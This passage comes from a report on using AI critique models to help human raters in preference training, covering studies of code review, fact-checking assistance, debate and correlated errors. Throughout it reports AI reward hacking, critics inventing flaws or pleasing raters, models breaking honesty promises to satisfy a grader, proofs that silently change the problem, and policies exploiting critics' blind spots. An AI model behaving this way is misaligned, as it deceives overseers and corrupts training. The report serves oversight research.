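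By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Programmers altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, and in response to 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures suggest that many comments were useful, but programmers can ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one.

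The reviewer also found a large share of known serious problems using only a small fraction of the computation spent writing the code. But as the researchers reduced its computation, its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test covered only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't measure how many problems both the reviewer and the programmers had missed.

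Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their view, a comment is worth showing only if this quantity is positive:

p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a critic's comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another five. If catching the flaw is worth 20 minutes, comments like it have to be right more than 40% of the time to be worth showing. If the flaw is an exploit that training would amplify, and catching it is worth 95 minutes, they only have to be right more than 10% of the time. A critic for raters should therefore usually report less certain problems than a critic for programmers.

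Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish their reviewer from the automatic checks they use to train models. The checks are allowed to be oversensitive because nobody has to read their comments. Raters fall between the two, since their verdicts train the policy but they have to check each comment themselves.

Checking a comment can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes an hour, a rater with a ten-minute limit can't finish it, and the comment about the 95-minute exploit has to be right 65% of the time to be worth showing.

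### Criticism of arguments without a known answer

Tests can show that code is wrong, but many questions in philosophy, ethics and AI safety have no agreed answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025; publicly available since July 2026) suggests judging the arguments instead of the conclusions. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments, about half written by AI models. Experts rated how central the criticized point was, how strongly the critique undermined it, and whether the critique was correct and clear.

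One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken, though plausible, because the first premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

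Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on how well they ranked critiques of the same argument. Mistakes counted more when the expert's scores for the critiques were further apart. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random rankings. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophical questions.

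AI-written critiques in the dataset were weak more often than human-written ones. The researchers deliberately included many AI critiques that their best AI judges disagreed about, so this doesn't show how good a typical one is. Newer models may also do better. But a rater who relies on such critiques still has to work out which ones are right, and the experts typically took 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of a short argument.

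## How to show AI help to raters without making them defer to it

A critique contains a verdict that an output is flawed, along with reasons. A rater who can't easily check the reasons may agree with the verdict even when it is wrong. How often raters over-rely on critiques in this way depends a great deal on which parts of the assistant's work they see.

Combining people with AI models often doesn't help. Recchia and colleagues summarize a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. When the AI was better than the people, the team typically did worse than the AI, but when the people were better,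 the team did better than either alone. Rating is a decision task, and AI models now outperform typical raters on much of it, so a developer can't assume that a rater with an assistant will do better than the assistant alone.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of what to show raters. It compared nine ways of helping people check facts, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. The raters were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, with no special skill in fact-checking.

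The assistant was a Gemini model trained to check a sentence in stages. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the model's confidence.

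The model alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

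Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's report. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and isn't itself a published figure.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
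| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The selected quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. A bare verdict with a confidence score also led raters to rely too much on the AI, even though the score was fairly accurate and was low on these sentences.

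The quotations may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong, because the model sometimes found the right page but misinterpreted it. A rater who sees the page without the verdict can still reach the correct conclusion.

The interface warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but this didn't stop them from over-relying on it. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

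Average accuracy can hide this problem, and it matters less for preference training than how often raters misjudge the sentences that the assistant got wrong. If raters kept performing at the rates in the table, showing them reasoning and verdicts would give higher average accuracy than showing only quotations once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. But they would misjudge 55% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, compared with 36% if they saw only quotations.

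### Help that stops helping

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took a majority vote on each difficult sentence. Combining these votes with the model's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The unassisted ratings came from the first round of the experiment, while the assisted round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help were right about 74.1% of the difficult sentences, almost the same as the 75.1% for raters who had been given quotations.

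By that later round, unassisted raters' accuracy had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The most leading form of help, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it in place may therefore be making experienced raters less accurate.

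### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

Letting people decide only the cases where the AI has low confidence saves a lot of work. In the DeepMind experiment, people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that the model got about 236 sentences wrong, and that about 125 of these were among the 1,638 it was confident about. Even in the best combination, these unchecked mistakes made up about three quarters of the remaining errors. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

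Confidence is also much less informative on some tasks than on others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, with 420 people. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included science questions, long stories, factual searches and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. On 952 test items, which excluded one source that was too easy for the model, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from the people was right 49.9% of the time.

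The best way of combining people's answers with the model's reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain may not be real. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so always choosing correctly between them could have gained almost nine points. The model's confidence did not indicate well enough which items these were.

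On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant steered a conversation toward obtaining a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. Assigning each type of problem to whichever handles it better, people or the model, might work better than relying on the model's confidence, though Xu and colleagues haven't tested this.

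They also tried two ways of helping people with the items on which the model was least confident. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the improvement was clear only on items where the model was right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items where the model was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and participants adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

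In the other method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to a person. It then combined the answers. This raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that required several separate facts, and it also helped with questions about long stories. But on twelve graduate-level science questions, it reduced the number of correct majority answers from six to one.

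The method also failed on every deception transcript. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who answered them had no chance to catch the deception. A developer who divides up a rating task should still ask at least one person to consider the overall question.

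Participants in these experiments could use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the "unassisted" answers may not be fully independent of AI. The participants also weren't subject experts, and experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

### Answering what they know and deferring otherwise

An earlier experiment made talking with an AI model look like a very effective form of help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) let people question an unreliable assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in school and professional subjects. The others were about QuALITY stories, which participants had too little time to read in full.

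| | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY, five-minute limit | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

The results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Raters judging new outputs rarely get such feedback.

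Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that longer conversations about MMLU questions tended to end in wrong answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

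A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain. Suppose that people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They will be right 57% of the time (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25), as they were without help. When asked directly, the model was also right 57.2% of the time. If people defer to it instead of guessing, their accuracy rises to

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

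This nearly matches the team's result, and it doesn't require anyone to detect any of the model's mistakes. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. If it does worse on the questions they don't know, deferring would explain less of the gain.

Such a team is more accurate than either member but is poorly suited to preference training. Where raters lack knowledge, their verdicts repeat the assistant's, so they also approve any mistake the assistant misses. People may not realize how little they have checked. On 84 MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote had the maximum possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time.

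The reanalysis did not find this pattern for the QuALITY questions, where participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. Many participants asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked it up in the story. They used the assistant much as the DeepMind raters used the selected quotations, to find evidence they could judge for themselves.

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues with GPT-3.5, people who questioned the model without first reading its arguments for both answers did significantly worse than the model alone. They did worse even though the researchers had advised them to use questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking about each answer separately.

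Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply gave the correct answer this time. In 40, participants exposed a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Questioning the model can therefore reveal mistakes, but it clearly did so in only about a fifth of the 192 cases.

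### Two debaters instead of one adviser

Debate is another way to avoid deference, because a rater can't simply follow the AI's advice when two models defend opposing answers. Each model can also strengthen its case by pointing out flaws in the opposing answer that the other model leaves out.

The first clear success with human judges used human debaters in place of AI models. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people, mostly experienced competitive debaters. The debaters could read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the quotations the debaters chose to reveal. The software marked real quotations, so debaters couldn't invent them. After each round, the judge could ask for another or give a final probability for each answer. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score,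 by about as much as raising the probability of the right answer from 80% to 83% would add.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. More than half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the expert obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert could do better. In debate, 46% of the errors occurred because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

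Later experiments with AI debaters had better results. According to the research review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and AI judges have been more accurate with debate than with a consultant who is wrong half the time. One of the papers it covers, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found that making debaters more persuasive improved the accuracy of AI judges, while making consultants more persuasive reduced it.

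Debate can also help people who start with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

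Debate clearly helped, but people still got 42% of the answers wrong. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, and real assistants are usually right more often than that. A rater who always followed an assistant with 90% accuracy would be right more often than the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates, but would also approve every mistake the assistant made. Consultancy is therefore a better guide to what happens when an assistant argues for a wrong answer than to how accurate raters will be on ordinary outputs.

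Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can reply to each other. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments with short debates and incomplete access to the source text didn't improve judges' accuracy. When debaters and judges have the same access to information, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting judges answer directly. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no secret text, but they probably knew much more about the topics than the participants did.

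The DeepMind experiment lacked some of these advantages. Raters saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, with no rebuttals. They were right about 64.9% of the difficult sentences, not significantly below the 67.3% for raters without help. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that the reports contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. Raters didn't over-rely on the reports, perhaps only because they ignored them.

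### Choosing what raters see

These results support showing raters the evidence before the AI's conclusion. For a factual claim, the screen could display the sentence beside the passage meant to support it, and reveal the assistant's verdict only after the rater has recorded one. A program should confirm that each quotation appears in the source. A critique inevitably reveals that there may be a flaw, but the interface can show the failing input or contradictory passage first and leave out statements of how serious or certain the problem is. None of these experiments tested such a design for critiques of long outputs, but it seems worth trying because people working with CriticGPT kept some of the nonexistent problems it reported.

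To choose between designs, developers should compare raters who have the assistant's help with similar raters who don't, on cases where the assistant is wrong, rather than rely on average accuracy or raters' satisfaction. They also need to include experienced raters and should repeat the comparison as raters improve. If raters do as well without the assistant, removing it saves time and keeps their judgments independent.

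Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure makes sense only if its confidence predicts its accuracy on that kind of task. Even then, people should judge a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's verdict. If they keep finding mistakes in one type of output, the developer can send all outputs of that type to people, whatever the AI's confidence.

Debate takes more reading, so it is best used for disputes that depend on material the rater has no time to study. The debaters should quote that material and answer each other's points. Judges also need to hear the reply to whatever persuaded them before deciding. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a third of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round would have let the other debater respond.

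## How the critique model becomes a new point of failure

Raters depend on what the critique model finds, however well the interface presents its critiques. The same model usually critiques every output, so its mistakes reach all the raters and can cause consistent errors that more ratings won't correct.

A critique model can introduce errors into preference training in five ways. It can report flaws in sound work. It can miss the policy's mistakes because both models learned from similar material. Raters can assume a response is good because the critic reported no problems. The critic can learn to write critiques that the raters who train it like, whether or not they are accurate. Finally, the policy can learn to produce flaws that the critic doesn't detect.

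### Inventing flaws in sound work

Asking a model for criticism can make it report faults that aren't there. CriticGPT reported some nonexistent bugs, and other models have done much worse on simple programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models from 2025 or earlier more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. Without running the programs, the models had to say whether each one met its description.

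On one of the three test sets, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 73.2%. It caught few additional bugs, since its acceptance of buggy programs fell only from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection of correct programs rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

In 48% of the explanations for rejecting a correct program, the models gave faulty logic as the reason, often without an input that would expose the error. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Raters have to investigate objections like these, whereas they can easily ignore a complaint about style.

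Training can also encourage a critique model to invent problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to describe the problems in a proof and grade the proof as an expert would. A verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof a low grade could earn the full reward even if the problem it described didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade. With this check in the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. However, the second model also produced the quality scores, so some of the gain could come from critiques that scored well with that model without being better.

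*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding critics indirectly, based on how their comments change an answer, made some so conservative that they encouraged the model to keep its answers unchanged. Others became so aggressive that they risked turning correct answers into wrong ones.

### Sharing the policy's mistakes

Developers often build the critic and the policy from the same starting model, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT and ChatGPT. If that model has learned a common misconception about a medicine, the policy may repeat it and the critic may fail to flag it.

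Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure, CAPA, corrects for chance agreement, but it bases the chance level on the two models' accuracy. It also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that confidently choose different wrong answers don't count as agreeing. Among 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

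Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. When two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

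Neither result shows why this happens. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a faulty answer key makes every model that knows the right answer appear to share a mistake. The problem also extends beyond language models to other kinds of AI judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial decision model.

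Models also tend to favor answers from models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judge models in the study favored models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

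AI judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. Goel and colleagues cite research in which judges favored longer answers or answers in a particular position, though people sometimes do too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that AI judges consistently underestimated the correctness of code written by people. A critic with such a bias could teach the policy to write in a style familiar to the critic.

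### How many flaws get past both

A shared miss is a flaw that both the rater and the critic fail to notice. If raters miss 40% of flaws, the critic misses 20%, and their misses are independent, then 8% of flaws are shared misses (0.4 × 0.2). If raters instead miss every flaw that the critic misses, shared misses rise to 20% of flaws, and raters find no flaws beyond those the critic finds.

Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ:

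0.4 × 0.2 + ρ√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08 + 0.196ρ

Hossain and colleagues found correlations among AI judges of 0.21 in their main group and 0.56 among three stronger models. If a rater and a critic were correlated to the same degree, 12% of flaws would get past both at the lower correlation and 19% at the higher. The 19% is almost as high as it would be if their misses overlapped completely. Raters and critics may be less alike than two AI models are, but a developer who multiplies their miss rates is assuming that their misses are independent.

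### Taking silence for approval

A critique model may report no problems because there are none, because it missed them, or because it couldn't open a source or run the code. A rater with ten minutes can't tell which of these happened.

Few experiments seem to have tested what raters do when a critic finds nothing. In the closest evidence, from Jain and colleagues, raters who saw an AI's mistaken verdicts and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters. A critic that reports no problems is in effect giving a verdict that the output is sound. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also treated a search that found no contradiction as proof of correctness, and a critic's silence can look like the result of such a search.

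Suppose a critic misses 20% of flaws, and raters search less when it is silent, so they miss 70% of the remaining flaws instead of 40%. If the misses are independent, 14% of flaws now get past both instead of 8%. That is still much lower than the 40% that raters miss alone, so the critic appears to be a success. But if the critic never notices a particular exploit, raters now miss that exploit 70% of the time, up from 40% without the critic.

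A critic can reverse what training rewards if it causes more raters to miss an exploit. Suppose the share who miss it rises from 40% to 70%. If those raters prefer the flawed answer 80% of the time, and raters who notice the exploit always reject it, that answer's share of the votes rises from 32% to 56%. A critic can therefore improve ratings on average and still cause training to favor an exploit that unassisted raters would have discouraged.

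An automatic system can approve any answer in which the critique model finds no flaw. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran their verifier many times and marked a proof as correct if no run found a valid problem. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labeling. The researchers' checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every run misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept that flaw.

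A critic could instead list what it checked and what it couldn't. A rater who reads "I compared all twelve quotations with their sources but didn't run the code" would know where to start checking, although someone would have to verify the list.

### Learning to please the raters

When raters' preferences determine the critic's reward, training can reward the critic for fooling them, just as it can reward the policy for doing so. Training on inserted bugs limits this because raters can check a critique against a description of the bug. On natural outputs, nobody has described the flaw in advance, so raters are more likely to prefer a critique that is impressive but wrong.

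Critique models readily learn to exploit automatic rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a critique model for covering the points that people had made, and it learned to produce far too many critiques. They switched to a reward that also counted precision, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critique. This raised the new reward even as the reward for correct verdicts fell.

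A model can also learn to act on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, teaching some that the grader rewarded completing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the task-completion copies broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of cases and the honesty copies in 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These models weren't critics, but a critic trained for a long time on raters' approval might similarly learn to give raters what it expects them to like.

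Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, warn of this problem on the social network X, where users rate the notes that others attach to misleading posts. AI models trained to earn high helpfulness ratings might write persuasive but inaccurate notes, though this is still only a prediction.

### Whether a persuasive critic could mislead raters

Current models are persuasive enough to make this a concern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with an AI model or a human about a policy question. The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters shifted them by about 8.

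The models' main advantage seems to have been the number of claims they made. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models' speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were inaccurate (0.05).

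A critic that produces a long list of objections has the same advantage over a rater with little time. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on political questions, which have no answer key, and listeners weren't asked to check each claim. A rater who runs a failing test is much harder to mislead than one who reads an argument about a policy. The AI's effect also shrank to about 2 points after five to ten months, but a rater's verdict goes into the training data long before then.

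Developers could limit a critic to its few best-supported objections. The critic would then miss some real bugs, since longer critiques catch more of them, but raters would have time to check each point.

### Letting the policy find the gaps

If the critic reliably overlooks one kind of flaw, the policy can raise its reward by producing more of it. *RLVP* (2026) describes this as moving the exploit to a new place. The researchers used the policy model as its own critic. This critic could detect some hidden failures in existing records, but it was useless as a training reward. Even when given the rules, it missed nearly all violations that depend on an earlier step, such as overwriting a file without having read it, as did larger critics.

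A critic can miss an exploit that lies outside the part of the answer it checks. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that models sometimes subtly changed the problem. A model might add an assumption or prove a special case, then present the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be correct, so a critic that checks only the steps will approve it.

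The rate of shared misses before training, like the critic's catch rate, is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterward. Suppose that one exploit makes up 5% of flaws and always fools both the rater and the critic, and that their misses are independent for all other flaws. If their overall miss rates are 40% and 20%, as before, about 10.5% of flaws get past both at the start. The correlation between their misses is 0.13, low enough to seem reassuring. If training then raises the exploit's share to half of all flaws, 53% get past both, even though neither the rater nor the critic has become worse.

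### Telling the failures apart

The five failures leave different traces, and most of them are visible only to a developer who has experts check some of the outputs:

| Failure | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Inventing flaws | The critic objects to many outputs that experts consider sound |
| Sharing the policy's mistakes | The critic catches flaws that people inserted much more often than the policy's own |
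| Silence as approval | When the critic misses a known flaw, raters who use it catch that flaw less often than raters without it |
| Pleasing raters | Raters give critiques higher scores, but experts don't confirm a larger share of the claims |
| Gaps found by the policy | The critic objects less often during training, but experts find as many flaws as before |

The last pattern is easy to mistake for success, since a critic should also object less often when the policy is really improving.

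### Claims that raters can check

Supporters of AI critics can reply that raters don't have to trust the critics. A critic that points to a failing test is useful even if it is unreliable or trying to deceive, because the rater can run the test. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) formally requires each critique to come with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a contradiction, and counts the critique only if a checker can confirm it within a fixed budget. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar separation for scientific reviewing, in which the person who writes a critique can't alone turn it into a recommendation.

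The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false alarm takes the rater a few minutes to check and reject, while training may reward a missed flaw and make it more common. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) applies this reasoning to mathematics by accepting a solution only if it passes the verifier five times in a row. The paper says the verifier seldom misses critical errors, but doesn't measure how often it does.

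This works well against invented flaws and persuasive critiques if raters have time to check. It doesn't help with the other three failures, because a critic that misses a flaw makes no claim about it to check. False alarms can also be burdensome. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) notes that curl, a widely used open-source program, ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Raters who find nineteen false alarms in a row may well dismiss the twentieth objection without checking it.

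### Using different critics

Hossain and colleagues found that, among leading models, choosing a critic from another developer did little to avoid shared mistakes. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. However, the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and three of the leading models did better on their own, at 93.3%. The small models differed from the leading ones partly because they made many mistakes of their own. Such mistakes matter less for critics than for judges, since critics don't have to vote. A weak critic that finds one real flaw is useful if the rater can confirm the flaw.

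Running the same critic repeatedly won't catch the flaws it can never recognize. Suppose that a critic misses 20% of flaws, with 10% that it can never recognize and 10% that it misses by chance. Five runs will catch nearly all of the flaws missed by chance, but no number of runs will bring the miss rate below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends first testing two checks on the generator's own errors. Adding more checks is worthwhile if the two rarely miss the same errors, but if they often do, it is better to spend the money on a different type of model, outside evidence or tools that can test the output.

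*Refute-or-Promote* describes an extreme failure. More than 80 AI agents, including some told to attack the claim, agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security hole. A single practical test showed that the hole didn't exist.

Giving critics separate jobs may work better than giving them all the same one. *QED* reports that a single verifier repeatedly missed critical problems when it had to check the problem statement, citations, logic and individual steps at once. But every additional critic has to process every output. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) concludes that groups of verifiers can greatly reduce blind spots but require a lot of resources, while random audits by a reliable checker require few resources but have only a small effect.

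### Fresh outputs and ratings without a critic

A critic can lose accuracy as the policy changes, so developers need to keep testing and retraining it on new outputs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that when the generator and verifier start from the same model, the verifier may be most overconfident about the answers that the generator produces most easily. Good results on an older test set therefore don't show that the critic can judge what the policy writes now.

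*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates part of this work. At intervals during training, a model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the current policy and looks for serious flaws that appear only in the high-scoring ones. Training then penalizes those flaws. This can catch an exploit soon after it begins to spread, but only if the comparing model recognizes it as a flaw, which it won't if it has the same blind spot as the critic.

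Developers should also keep a control sample, a random set of outputs that raters judge without the critic. Jain and colleagues used such a comparison to find that their assistant had stopped helping experienced raters. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs go to unassisted raters and raters approve about 70% of outputs, the developer can detect a difference in approval rates of roughly three percentage points. To learn which group is right, the developer needs experts to judge some of the same outputs, starting with those that unassisted raters rejected but assisted raters approved after the critic found nothing.

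A developer can also use the overlap between what raters and the critic catch in the control sample to estimate how many outputs are flawed, but the estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 100 outputs are flawed, and unassisted raters catch 60 of them while the critic catches 80. If their misses are independent, both will catch 48 of the same outputs, and the developer can estimate the total as 60 × 80 / 48 = 100. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. But if raters miss everything the critic misses, both will catch the same 60, and the estimate falls to 60 × 80 / 60 = 80. This leaves out the 20 flawed outputs that got past both, which the developer will find only if experts check outputs that neither flagged.

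## Whether better evaluation removes exploits or only makes them costlier

Better raters, longer rating times and critics all reduce the share of flawed outputs that win approval, but none reduces it to zero. How much the remaining flaws matter depends on how strongly training selects for them. A flaw that gets past raters once in 100,000 outputs is negligible if it stays that rare, but serious if training makes it common.

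### The objection from computer security

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. He remembers opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

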